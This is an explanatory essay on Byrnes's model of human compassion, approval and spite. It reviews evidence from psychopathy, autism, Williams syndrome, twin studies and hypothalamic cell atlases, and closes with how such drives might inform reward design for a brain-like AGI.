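### What pride and argument add

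Sympathy is an unreliable motive for helping people far away because looking away is an easier escape from the discomfort. Suppose seeing the photograph of the refugee is worth −0.12 to a woman, and a donation would cost her 0.05. Donating would leave her 0.07 better off than continuing to look, but turning the page would leave her 0.12 better off. The puzzle for Byrnes is why anyone keeps paying attention.

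He thinks part of the answer is pride. People enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate because others would admire them for it. He also uses pride to explain why people often feel better after helping someone than they did to begin with, since sympathy would only remove the discomfort. Anxiety can also keep pulling attention back to something upsetting, and love or a general interest in people may do the same.

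Pride also affects the kind of help people give. If people cared only about how others felt, they would have some reason to slip a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people would be horrified to do this, and Byrnes attributes their reluctance to the wish for approval, which usually outweighs sympathy when the two conflict.

However, the desire for approval often gives people little reason to help those far away. Byrnes discusses what the blogger Jai calls the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics, the tendency to blame people who get involved with a problem and don't solve it, while ignoring those who do nothing. He explains that if Alice chats with Bob while he is suffering and then leaves, observers learn that she doesn't care much about him, but if she has never met him, they learn almost nothing from her failure to help. Someone who ignores a famine abroad therefore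 risks little disapproval, unless their friends already admire people who give.

Argument can help to create such friends. It can also make up for people's weak response to statistics, because a person who accepts that every life matters equally has a reason to prefer saving a thousand people to saving one. In *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argues for this kind of "rational compassion" in place of empathy. Byrnes agrees with most of Bloom's practical advice but thinks rational compassion and empathy are connected. In his view, people accept a moral principle when thinking about it feels right, and it feels right largely because of sympathy and pride.

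Sympathy seems a plausible explanation for why someone accepts the first step of an argument for helping distant strangers, that suffering is bad, but a less plausible one for the later steps. It doesn't explain why she then gives to a charity that treats intestinal worms in people she never pictures, rather than to one that sends her photographs of a smiling child. Pride in being consistent might explain that choice, and so might the approval of friends who like careful reasoning. On either account, an inherited reward has come to support an idea that would have meant nothing to any other animal, and the learned world model explains much of her choice.

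### How people stop caring

The same mechanism can make people indifferent to suffering, or even pleased by it. A person may not think about the victims, or may believe they are doing fine. The victims may seem unimportant, which lowers arousal. The flag for thinking about another person may fail to switch on, perhaps because the observer is paying attention to a victim's deformity instead of their face, or because the victim seems more like a machine than someone with wishes. Finally, the victims may seem like enemies.

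People can also have a motive to see others in these ways. Sympathy with a suffering person is unpleasant, so any thought that weakens it brings relief. A slave owner who felt some pity could reduce it by deciding that slaves don't feel much, and the relief would reward him each time he thought so. Sympathy can therefore contribute to dehumanisation, the denial of other people's full humanity. Hostile emotions can also lead people to dehumanise other groups, according to *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* by Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues.

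In the formula, a victim's suffering has a value of 0 if the victim is seen as a thing, because the flag stays off. If the victim is seen as an enemy at −0.5, with arousal of 1, the same suffering has a value of +0.4. Someone who enjoys humiliating a prisoner must recognise that the prisoner can feel humiliated. On this account, indifference and cruelty should often have different causes, although propaganda that calls people vermin may encourage both.

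People also make the opposite mistake, as when a child worries about a teddy bear's feelings. Byrnes expects anyone who tries to build a similar drive into a brain-like AGI to face both problems.

People can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier and still want his side to lose. Byrnes suggests that the friend-or-enemy value can flip within a second or two, depending on what a person is paying attention to. Allowing for such quick changes makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. The reader who had asked about enemies said he couldn't tell whether the answers came from one consistent model or from parts added along the way. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of explaining results after the fact. He said he thought almost no psychological experiment could settle such questions, because he could easily explain either outcome.

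Experiments on rats may be more useful here. Rats that had never lived with a Long-Evans rat often fought with the trapped stranger once it was out of the tube, so they may have seen it as an enemy rather than just uninteresting. If they would also work to keep the door shut, that would be the first good evidence that the spiteful half of the circuit is evolutionarily old.

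## People whose social motives differ while intelligence is spared

People with psychopathy seem to understand others well without caring about them, which suggests that a large world model isn't enough to produce social motives. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. The physician James Prichard called it "moral insanity" in 1837. Experiments suggest that psychopaths can mostly tell right from wrong, though many writers after Prichard assumed they can't.

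### Right answers to moral questions

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In one dilemma, flipping a switch would kill one person and save five. In another, the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge. All three groups were less willing to approve of killing someone by hand, and the groups' answers didn't differ reliably. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right from wrong but don't care.

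Fourteen men are too few to show that the groups think alike. In four of the eleven dilemmas where the killing would benefit others, the psychopaths' approval rate was 20 to 40 percentage points higher. These men also do not show that high intelligence can exist without concern for others, because IQ scores were available for only seven of the psychopaths and averaged about 82.

Larger samples give similar results. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at only 0.16 with making the unusual choice in dilemmas, which was to sacrifice one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less mature moral reasoning. It therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either, and some philosophers would recommend the unusual choice. A smaller analysis gave preliminary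 evidence that psychopathic people consider different things when they judge an act. Some of the studies found that they were less concerned about harm and fairness, while another found less concern of every kind.

Earlier research had suggested that psychopaths can't distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, asked 109 prisoners to sort wrongs into the two kinds and found that a prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did. But as Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, the prisoners knew that exactly half the items belonged in each category, and intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers. An intelligent prisoner could have worked out how other people use the word "moral". The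 prisoners with the weakest emotions did worse, however, so feeling may contribute something to moral knowledge.

A psychopath may also give the answers he thinks the researcher wants. He has to know the expected answers to do this, so his responses would still show that he knows what society forbids, though not that he thinks it wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits affect both judgments. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles and could miss a problem with judging acts that distress a victim.

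People with psychopathy therefore have at most slightly impaired moral knowledge, but they care much less about others. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites evidence that psychopathic traits predict what people say they would *do* in a dilemma better than they predict what people judge to be right. So knowing about others is probably not enough to make someone care about them.

Psychopaths could lack a reward for others' happiness that is as old as the mammals, so their deficit doesn't show that the missing motive is unique to humans. Similarly, some people are born unable to feel pain, and many of them have normal intelligence. They can learn that a hot stove damages the skin, but touching one doesn't hurt them. Their condition isn't evidence that pain evolved after our ancestors split from chimpanzees.

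### Too little arousal

Byrnes thinks the people usually called sociopaths have unusually low physiological arousal. In his model, arousal multiplies the response of the compassion/spite circuit but not that of most other innate drives, so such a person would feel hunger normally but other people's feelings only faintly.

Suppose a man likes his sister (0.5) and could steal money from her that is worth 0.1 to him. Whether his arousal is high or low, he understands equally well that she would be very upset (−0.8). If his arousal is 0.8, her distress is worth −0.32 to him, and the theft leaves him 0.22 worse off. If his arousal is 0.1, her distress is worth only −0.04 to him, and the theft leaves him 0.06 better off.

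The same setting would weaken the wish for approval. Byrnes uses this to explain the "pity play", which the psychologist Martha Stout considers a sign of a sociopath. For someone who hardly minds how others see them, appealing for pity is a useful tactic with no downside. Low arousal should also weaken spite, so such a person might hurt people for gain but wouldn't enjoy it much.

The evidence on arousal is mixed. Lorber (2004), in *Psychophysiology of Aggression, Psychopathy, and Conduct Problems*, analysed 95 studies and linked psychopathy to low skin conductance both at rest and during tasks. Skin conductance is a measure of sweating, and it rises with arousal. *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression, psychopathy* (2022) covers 101 studies of antisocial behaviour and reports effects in both directions. The effects were largest for psychopathy and for the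 most violent offenders, but they depended on the task and the method of analysis.

Byrnes's theory requires low arousal in response to *people*, which fewer studies have tested. In *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions* (2022), Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues showed 88 male prisoners short videos of actors displaying emotions. The men had an average IQ of 99 and named the emotion correctly about 90% of the time. Those with higher psychopathy scores were no worse at this, although earlier meta-analyses had linked psychopathy to poorer recognition. Their skin conductance and heart rate responses were also no weaker. However, emotional faces didn't arouse the prisoners as a group any more than neutral ones did, so the videos may have been too dull to reveal a difference.

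Watching someone in pain may be a better test. *Reliability and Construct Validity of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised* reports that Swedish non-offenders who scored higher on coldheartedness sweated less when they saw others in pain and found the sight less unpleasant. It also cites a study in which prisoners responded less than other people, whether or not they had psychopathic traits. Prison, or the life that leads to it, might therefore blunt the response.

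Low arousal could also make people behave badly without directly affecting sympathy. Psychopathic people also respond less to threats, so they may just be less afraid of punishment. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find people who are calm in danger but strongly aroused by a friend's distress, or the reverse, and see which of them are callous.

### One label for different people

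The usual measure, the Psychopathy Checklist, has twenty items that a clinician scores from 0 to 2. Some concern callousness and lack of remorse, others impulsiveness and early behavioural problems. Cima and colleagues counted anyone who scored at least 26 out of 40 as a psychopath. One man could reach that score mainly by being cold and manipulative, and another mainly by being reckless and often in trouble. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, different components of psychopathy push moral decisions in opposite directions, so a total score could hide real effects.

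*Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples* identifies groups of offenders who fit descriptions of "manipulative" and "explosive" psychopathy. Byrnes makes a similar division among people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, a related condition: he thinks some essentially have a problem with anger and others have low arousal. Only the low-arousal group would be a good test of his circuit.

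The checklist also makes it harder to use psychopathy to choose between the three views. If concern for reputation depends on the same evolutionarily old reward as compassion, people who lack one should also lack the other. Psychopaths do seem to lack both sympathy and guilt, but clinicians look for both deficits when they make the diagnosis, so they would be less likely to diagnose someone who had only one.

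One of Byrnes's readers said she had almost no guilt or concern for others, but had always been extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. A separate circuit for approval could easily explain this. Byrnes suggested instead that she might feel guilt without noticing it, or might have learned long ago to avoid thinking about others' suffering because it hurt too much. He thinks her sensitivity to opinion could come from unusually strong arousal when someone pays attention to her. One person's description of herself is weak evidence, and Byrnes called his answer very speculative.

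### Autism and being watched

Autistic people may show a more selective difference. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) asked ten autistic adults and eleven controls (numbers from NEJM Clinician) to donate real money to charity, both alone and with an observer in the room. The controls gave more when someone was watching, as in many earlier experiments, but the autistic adults did not. Both groups did better on a test of attention when watched, so the autistic adults had evidently noticed the observer.

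Izuma and colleagues concluded that autistic people can't take into account what others think of them, and saw the result as support for specialised brain systems for reputation. Innate systems of this kind would fit the new-circuit view. But people can also learn specialised abilities, such as reading, so a selective difficulty in adults doesn't show that evolution added a circuit.

A later experiment, *Reputation management* (2013), suggests that autistic adults can work out when a good impression would benefit them. The 19 autistic participants again gave no more to charity when watched. For some participants, the observer was also the recipient and would later have a chance to give money back. In this condition, autistic adults did give more when watched, though the increase was smaller than in other adults. They may care less about making a good impression when it brings no other benefit,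 which would be a difference in motive. The researchers' own explanation is that autistic people have a weaker expectation that others will return a favour.

Studies of children are harder to interpret. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé (2012) asked children to rate pictures, then rate them again in front of an experimenter who said she had drawn one. Most children without autism then rated her picture higher, but autistic children didn't. The researchers attribute this to a weaker interest in social life. But an autistic child may want the experimenter to like him and still think he should answer honestly. In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, autistic children gave less to an anonymous player when someone was watching. Some of them did protect their reputation when it was openly at risk,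 and as a group they did so no less than other children. Merely being watched didn't affect the other children, though it did affect the 5-year-olds whom Engelmann and colleagues tested.

There are good reasons not to describe autism as a lack of social motivation. Many autistic people say they need other people, and there is some evidence that they feel more distress than average when others suffer. Social anxiety also makes the experiments harder to interpret. *Audience effects* notes that about 30% of autistic people have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people respond more strongly to an audience. In a group of ten, if three anxious people gave much more when watched and the other seven gave slightly less, the average could stay the same even though everyone had responded to the audience.

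Strong feelings can also look like indifference. Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that some people find eye contact so arousing that it becomes unpleasant, and that avoiding it leads to autism. He makes a similar point about sympathy. Someone who sees one piece of litter in a park may pick it up, but someone who finds a dumpster's worth will probably walk to another part of the park. A person overwhelmed by a friend's crying might likewise leave the room. Measuring arousal when the friend starts to cry would help to distinguish a very strong response from a very weak one.

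If autistic people with little concern for reputation had ordinary concern for others' welfare, it would be harder to explain both motives with one reward. The evidence from donations is mixed. According to *Reduced social preferences in autism*, autistic participants gave less often, and in smaller amounts, to charities that help people than to charities for animals, the environment or mental health. The pictures and descriptions of the charities for people also influenced them less. They were clearly willing to help others, including people with mental illness. But their concern for human strangers may not have been entirely typical, so the experiment doesn't show that only their concern for reputation differed.

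### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome often approach strangers as if they were old friends. They are missing about 25 neighbouring genes from one copy of chromosome 7. The deletion is present from conception, so upbringing can't be the original cause of their friendliness, though it may affect how they express it.

Some of the same genes may influence how friendly dogs are. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared dogs with wolves that were used to people and linked friendliness towards humans to variants in and around genes from the corresponding stretch of the dog genome. The study was small and found only an association, so it doesn't prove that these variants made dogs friendly. If the link holds up, changes to genes that people share with dogs and wolves can greatly alter how an individual treats strangers, which would be another case of retuning.

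Most people with Williams syndrome have some intellectual disability, so it is not a clean case of a changed motive with intelligence spared. A child with the syndrome may run up to strangers partly because she hasn't learned that some of them are dangerous. Still, these children are more interested in strangers than other children are, even though they generally find it harder to learn. If social interest simply grew with intelligence, we would expect them to be less interested. An interest in meeting strangers is also different from concern for their welfare, and someone could have one without much of the other.

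### What heritability can show

Smaller inherited differences are part of an argument against shard theory, which holds that people learn their values from a few crude innate rewards. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that this leaves too little for genes to do, because many values, including political and religious ones, are partly heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people:

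heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If concern for rules correlated at 0.5 in identical twins and 0.3 in fraternal twins (invented figures), its heritability would be about 40%. Miller argues that such heritability would be surprising if people got their values from experience and from rewards that were much the same in everyone.

The argument works against a theory in which everyone starts with identical rewards and learning rates, but shard theory can allow these to vary. Suppose one girl inherits a tendency to feel physiological arousal of 0.9 when her teacher looks at her, while another feels only 0.3. If they like the teacher equally, the teacher's approval is three times as rewarding to the first girl, who will probably come to care more about school rules. A twin study would then find that concern for rules is heritable, although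 neither girl was born with any concept of rules. Byrnes thinks much of personality develops this way, as people try out different behaviors throughout life and keep the ones that suit their innate dispositions.

Twin studies also can't show where in the brain the difference lies. Genes could affect the strength of a reward in the hypothalamus, the learning rate in the striatum, or the cortex's ability to imagine what other people think. Any of these could make identical twins more alike in their values.

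Heritability also doesn't indicate how old a mechanism is. Height is highly heritable, but it depends partly on growth hormone, which humans share with fish. The number of eyes a person has is hardly heritable, because nearly everyone has two. If all humans had an identical, newly evolved circuit for approval, it would add nothing to the heritability of caring about one's reputation, and an old circuit that varied in strength between people could account for all of that heritability.

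## What differs in the human hypothalamus and brainstem

If evolution gave humans a new reward circuit or adjusted an old one, there should be a physical difference in the brain. On Byrnes's account, most innate rewards come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so those are the places to look first. Until a few years ago, researchers knew these regions mainly from rodents, but they now have detailed lists of the cell types in the human versions.

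The basic layout of the human hypothalamus is very old. Leopold and Averbeck note that the vertebrate brain has kept its basic layout for roughly half a billion years. They also explain that the hypothalamus and telencephalon grow from the same segment of the embryonic brain, and that structures in one segment tend to keep their relationship to each other as species evolve. We would expect this if the conserved-drive view were right. But prairie voles and meadow voles also share this layout, and only prairie voles form pair bonds, so the differences that matter for social behavior could be in the cells.

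### How a cell atlas is made

Almost all the cells in a person's brain contain the same genes, but different kinds of cell use different ones. To make a cell atlas, researchers take small pieces of donated brain, break them up and extract the cell nuclei. They label the RNA from each nucleus with a barcode unique to that nucleus and sequence it, which shows how active each gene was in that cell. Software groups nuclei with similar gene activity into clusters. Researchers treat each cluster as a cell type and often name it after a gene or two that it uses heavily.

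The number of cell types researchers find depends partly on how finely they divide the cells. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, sorted the same 433,369 nuclei into four groups at the coarsest level and 452 at the finest. The number also depends on how many cells researchers collect. Mice appear to have five subtypes of AgRP neurons, which help control appetite, while humans appear to have one, but the mouse data contained 5,244 of these cells and the human data only 373. Similarly, a mouse atlas based on more than eight million cells has about 5,300 clusters, while a human atlas based on about three million has 3,313. These counts don't show that mice have more kinds of brain cell than people.

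An atlas also leaves out most of the information needed to describe a circuit. Breaking up the tissue destroys the connections between cells, and gene activity measured after death doesn't show what made a neuron fire in life. An atlas can even miss genes that are active. Tadross and colleagues detected little activity from the gene for one appetite-related receptor in isolated human cell nuclei, but found plenty in intact slices of human hypothalamus.

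### The most varied part of the human brain

Kimberly Siletti and her team made the largest atlas of cell types in the human brain. According to Scientific American, they sampled 106 locations across the brain, almost entirely from three dead men. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters, divided into 3,313 subclusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex, which Siletti said had surprised the team a little.

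Much of this variety is in one group, which Siletti's team named "splatter" neurons because they had so little in common that they scattered across a plot of the data. They make up less than 9% of the cells in the atlas but about 35% of its subclusters, and they include more than half of all the hypothalamic neurons. The team thinks it has probably missed many more types, because some combinations of genes appeared in only one or two cells.

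In the atlas, the brainstem's parabrachial nuclei, which relay signals about taste, breathing and temperature, contain three groups of cells already known from mice. The main divisions among serotonin-producing neurons also match those in mice, but some of the human cells use combinations of genes that researchers had not described in mice. Siletti's team suggests that these cells could be specific to humans or could come from parts of the brainstem that the mouse studies didn't sample.

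### Diversity and the steering subsystem

Byrnes's two subsystems offer one explanation for why the deep structures are so varied. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, propose that each subsystem grows according to its own rule. Both rules have the form

number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)^k

where c is a constant and k says how fast new types appear as a region gets bigger. Chen and Macosko think k is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. Suppose it is 0.2 in one and 1.2 in the other (illustrative figures). A learning region with ten times as many neurons as another would then have about 1.6 times as many types, while a steering region would have about 16 times as many.

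Their explanation is that a general learning algorithm needs capacity, which more copies of the same parts can provide, while innate behaviour needs many special parts. To swallow, for instance, an animal must contract dozens of muscles in the head in the right order, without breathing in at the wrong moment, and it could choke if it had to learn this by trial and error. They think the human cortex grew so quickly after the split from chimpanzees because this growth only required more of what was already there.

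The cell-type counts are good evidence for a real difference between regions. The atlases weren't designed to test Byrnes's theory, and finding a patchwork of hundreds of specialised cell types in the cortex would have seriously weakened it. The cortex isn't entirely uniform, though. Siletti's team found that its excitatory neurons vary from area to area, and that one type occurs mostly in the frontal insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Jiang and colleagues disrupted cooperation in mice by inhibiting the anterior cingulate. A cell type like that might be a starting point for arguing that the cortex contains innate social machinery, but Chen and Macosko regard such variations as adjustments to a learning algorithm.

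Their interpretation of the deep structures is less secure, because a brainstem could contain hundreds of cell types for reflexes such as swallowing and for other bodily functions without any of them producing a reward signal. Siletti's clusters also largely follow the parts of the embryo that the cells came from, so some of the variety may reflect where neurons were born more than what they do. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* is also not an independent endorsement of Byrnes's division, since the researchers thank him in the acknowledgements for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for helping with the writing.

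The main limitation is that the neuron and cell-type counts come from regions of the mouse brain, so they don't show what happened to the hypothalamus in human ancestors. If anything, Chen and Macosko's account makes changes there more plausible. They argue that evolution keeps favouring new cell types in the steering subsystem, and say that even the midbrain has gained some recently, although they don't date any of these to after the split from chimpanzees. They also place the pallidum in the steering subsystem, which would put the extra vasopressin receptors that made meadow voles form bonds in a steering region.

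### Matching human cells to mouse cells

Tadross and colleagues looked for a mouse counterpart to each type of human hypothalamic neuron. They used only genes that both species have, and trained software to place human and mouse neurons on a common map, where cells with similar gene activity lie close together. They then averaged the position of each cluster and calculated how strongly every human cluster correlated with every mouse cluster. A match had to be good in absolute terms and also close to the best one available, so they adjusted each correlation:

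adjusted correlation = r − (m − r)

Here r is the correlation between a human cluster and a mouse cluster, and m is the human cluster's highest correlation with any mouse cluster. A possible match had to score above 0.7. Suppose a human cluster's highest correlation is 0.90. A second mouse cluster that correlates with it at 0.85 would score 2 × 0.85 − 0.90 = 0.80 and also count as a possible match, while a third at 0.78 would score 0.66 and not count. A human cluster whose highest correlation was 0.69 would have no match at all, even though it might differ very little from one that scored 0.71.

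Of the 413 human clusters, 131 (32%) had no mouse counterpart, and 70 of the 320 mouse clusters (22%) had no human one. Some clusters went unmatched because the two datasets covered slightly different areas. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both datasets covered well, 30 of 91 human clusters (33%) were unmatched, so incomplete sampling probably doesn't explain every case. Several of the unmatched human clusters belong to the dorsomedial nucleus, where one family of neurons seems more varied in humans than in mice.

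The method could miss real differences between the species or suggest false ones. The researchers trained the software for longer to bring the two species closer together, and the map relied on 1,404 genes that varied between cells in both species. A human cell that was unusual because of some other gene could therefore look ordinary. When several human and several mouse clusters resembled one another, the method kept only the strongest links, which could leave a cluster without a match even if the other species had a closely similar one.

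Human cells that matched mouse cells often differed from them too. One group of human neurons that restrain appetite has receptors for both leptin and GLP-1, the hormone that drugs such as semaglutide imitate. In mice, the two receptors are on separate groups of neurons. Human AgRP neurons have a receptor for the hormone angiotensin that their mouse counterparts lack. Tadross and colleagues also found a receptor involved in appetite in a human cluster that is probably in the medial preoptic area, but did not find it in the matching mouse cells. In mice, this area contains the neurons for parenting and for comforting others.

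These changes affect what existing cells respond to, much like those the retuning view describes. Most of the known examples concern appetite because the team specialises in obesity. They don't show that social circuits changed in the same way, but they make it hard to assume that a circuit still responds to the same signals just because its cells were conserved.

### From cell type to motive

*From identity to function*, written by members of the team behind the map, describes the 33% as evidence that the hypothalamus differs between the species in function as well as organisation. A difference in function is plausible, but gene activity alone can't establish it. To find out what a group of neurons does, researchers need to see when it is active, then switch it on or silence it and see how the animal's behaviour changes.

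In mice, researchers can study cells' gene activity, location and function together, as Catherine Dulac's laboratory helped to do for the preoptic region. The laboratory's work on parenting shows why function matters. Virgin males and mothers have much the same circuit, but hormones and experience make it work very differently, so someone comparing only their cell types might wrongly expect them to treat pups alike.

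Researchers have also begun to find cells for social need, the desire for company that grows when an animal is alone. Chen and Macosko cite a study of dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a part of the brainstem, and say that stimulating these neurons can produce the experience of social isolation. If people have the same cells, loneliness could be a conserved drive like thirst. Siletti's team found several types of dopamine neuron in the grey matter surrounding this part of the human brainstem, but researchers can't tell from the genes these neurons express which types, if any, become active when a person has been alone for a week.

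The closest thing to a functional test in people comes from patients with electrodes in their brains. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases suggest that deep structures can at least contribute to complex social feelings. But an electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, along with fibres that only pass through the area. The reports of extreme generosity also involved people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine system.

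When a patient reports shame during stimulation, it is also unclear what the stimulated cells do. They could be part of a circuit for shame that only humans have, or they could equally produce an unpleasant state that evolved earlier, perhaps one a chimpanzee feels when a dominant animal threatens it, which the person's cortex then interprets as shame. It is hard to tell which, because a chimpanzee stimulated in the same place couldn't describe what it felt.

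An unmatched cell type is even weaker evidence about motives, because a neuron that only humans have might regulate body temperature or the timing of puberty. Much of the hypothalamus's work has nothing to do with other people. Tadross and colleagues found unusual expression of genes linked to body weight in 291 of their 452 cell types, though that doesn't mean these cells exist to control weight.

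The circuit for a new motive might also not show up in a cell atlas. The mouse parenting circuit has about 6,000 neurons. Suppose humans had gained an approval circuit of the same size, and an atlas sampled one neuron in every 500. The atlas would contain 12 of the new cells. Tadross and colleagues merged any cluster of fewer than 50 cells with its nearest neighbour, so under their method those 12 would not appear as a separate type. The circuit could also be made of old cell types with new connections, which no list of cell types would show. The new-circuit view could therefore be right even if no new cell type is found.

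### The missing chimpanzee

Even a certain difference between people and mice would usually be too old to explain why people care about reputation and chimpanzees apparently don't. The ancestors of humans and mice separated roughly 90 million years ago, so the two lineages have had about 180 million years between them in which to gain or lose cell types. Only the last six million years of the human lineage came after the split from chimpanzees. If types had come and gone at a steady rate in both lineages, only about 4 of the 131 unmatched human clusters would date from that time:

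131 × 6/180 ≈ 4.4

The rate was probably not steady. A new cell type appeared in the adrenal glands of oldfield mice within the past 20,000 years, so the true figure could be zero or several times higher. The calculation still shows why a cell type's absence in mice is poor evidence that it is new in humans. The same problem arises in the cortex. Radaelli, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) compared several primates in *HCN channels reveal conserved and divergent physiology in supragranular pyramidal neurons* because human neurons differ from rodent ones in ways that may or may not be specific to humans.

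*Cross-species analysis defines the conservation of anatomically segregated VMH neuron populations* compares mice with macaques in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region that influences aggression, mating and energy use. It describes six main classes of neuron that occur in both species, though some of the genes that best identify a class in one species don't do so in the other. This is reasonable evidence that a common ancestor of mice, macaques and humans had the six classes, and that humans probably inherited them. But Tadross and colleagues distinguish 23 human clusters in this region, so a comparison of six broad classes could easily miss changes within a class. Other researchers have built an atlas of the deeper parts of the marmoset brain, including the hypothalamus, and linked it to human and mouse atlases.

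Researchers would need to compare humans with chimpanzees and at least one more distant relative to isolate what changed in humans. A type of neuron found in humans but not in chimpanzees, gorillas or macaques most likely arose in the human lineage, while one missing only in chimpanzees was probably lost in theirs. The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed* notes that the 2023 studies included a comparison of humans with four other primate species. A similar comparison of the medial preoptic area that included chimpanzees would be much more directly relevant to social motives than identifying many more human cell types.

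The same goes for oxytocin and vasopressin receptors. If people had far more vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum than chimpanzees and macaques, the difference would resemble the one between prairie and meadow voles, and would suggest that humans had come to value others more easily. But as the experiments on prairie voles without oxytocin receptors showed, a map of receptors can only suggest how they affect behavior.

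Oxytocin and vasopressin signaling also depends on the neurons that release the hormones, not just on the receptors. Tadross and colleagues describe a group of human vasopressin neurons that also express the gene for oxytocin and two other genes. Mouse cells don't express these marker genes together. The human neurons may release both hormones at once, but a receptor map can't show whether they do. If they do, the same arrangement of receptors could have different effects in the two species.

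A study of the developing hypothalamus comes closest to an anatomical argument for retuning, one of the three views. The Chinese Academy of Sciences summarises it as showing that human deep brain structures may keep the old developmental plan while changing the mix of neurons, their positions, their sensitivity to inputs and the stability of their outputs. The academy suggests that these changes "support advanced social cognition", but this is an interpretation based on when and where cells develop, not on any test of social behaviour.

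The anatomical changes since humans and mice shared an ancestor look most like retuning, because most cell types have a counterpart in the other species, but many of the counterparts have different receptors. I expect evolution continued in much the same way after the split from chimpanzees, so this slightly favours retuning. It favours the new-circuit view less, since the third of human clusters that are unmatched could be unmatched for reasons unrelated to motives. The conserved-drive view remains possible because all the relevant changes could be more than six million years old, in which case chimpanzees would have them too.

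## Whether a specification taken from animals would suffice for a brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI would learn by reinforcement, trying things and coming to prefer whatever brings more reward. Byrnes points out that the source code of such a system includes a formula for computing the reward, and that programmers can choose any formula they like. Mice, chimpanzees and people have an equivalent that evolved. If neuroscientists worked out the mouse's formula, programmers could try to copy it.

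The design is hypothetical. Today's language models get most of their abilities from predicting human text, so the hopes and worries about copied drives don't directly apply to them.

### Mammalian values as a first guess

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three ingredients: the values people share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part, they adopt the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and the panic or grief of a young animal separated from its caregivers.

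They propose using the list to improve an AI's first guess about what people want. The AI would start out unsure and learn by watching people. One of their examples is a household robot that might cook the family pet because meat is nutritious. Suppose that each time the robot sees someone stroke the cat, it doubles the odds it gives to the cat being a companion rather than food. Starting from even odds, it needs seven such sightings to be 99% sure. If it knows from the start that mammals form bonds of care, and so begins at nine to one, it needs only four, which shortens the period in which it might cook the cat.

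It is less clear whether the list is meant to describe people or the AI. A robot that knows people feel rage can predict them better. But Sarma and Hay also imagine an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", and such an AI might be prone to rage itself.

Their division amounts to an early version of the conserved-drive view, because it does not allow for an innate reward that arose or changed in the human lineage. None of the seven systems is a wish for approval or a dislike of unfairness, so cognition and culture would have to produce both. They rely on Panksepp's statement that living species differ more in their higher cortical abilities than in the structures beneath the cortex. That may be true on average, but in voles a small difference in those deeper structures can determine whether an animal bonds at all.

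The list is also far from a steering specification. It places care in the ventromedial hypothalamus and the oxytocin system. But later experiments on mice found neurons for parenting in the medial preoptic area, and some prairie voles without the oxytocin receptor still raised their pups. Even if the list named the right region, a programmer would still need to know what triggers the system, how strongly it responds and for how long.

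### Copying the human circuits, with edits

Byrnes would take the specification from people. To build what he calls a "social-instinct AGI", researchers would work out the innate drives behind human compassion and norm-following, edit them, and install the result. He contrasts this with a "controlled AGI", whose designers pick a particular goal and try to make the system pursue it. The designers of a social-instinct AGI wouldn't know exactly what it wanted, but they would trust it because they understood the drives that produced its wants.

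His most recent account is *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from mid-2026. He imagines that a team has built a clever, completely callous brain-like AGI and asks him what reward code to write. He considers four social rewards: Sympathy Reward, Approval Reward, and two that apply to enemies. Of these two, Schadenfreude Reward makes enemies' suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes a person want to pick fights. He would leave out both by never letting the friend-or-enemy value fall below zero.

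Even that edit could have side effects. On Byrnes's theory, people read others' feelings with predictors trained on their own feelings, so an AGI that had never felt spite might fail to notice it in someone else. He suggests that spite might have to stay in at a very low level, or only during training, unless programmers find another way for the AGI to recognise it.

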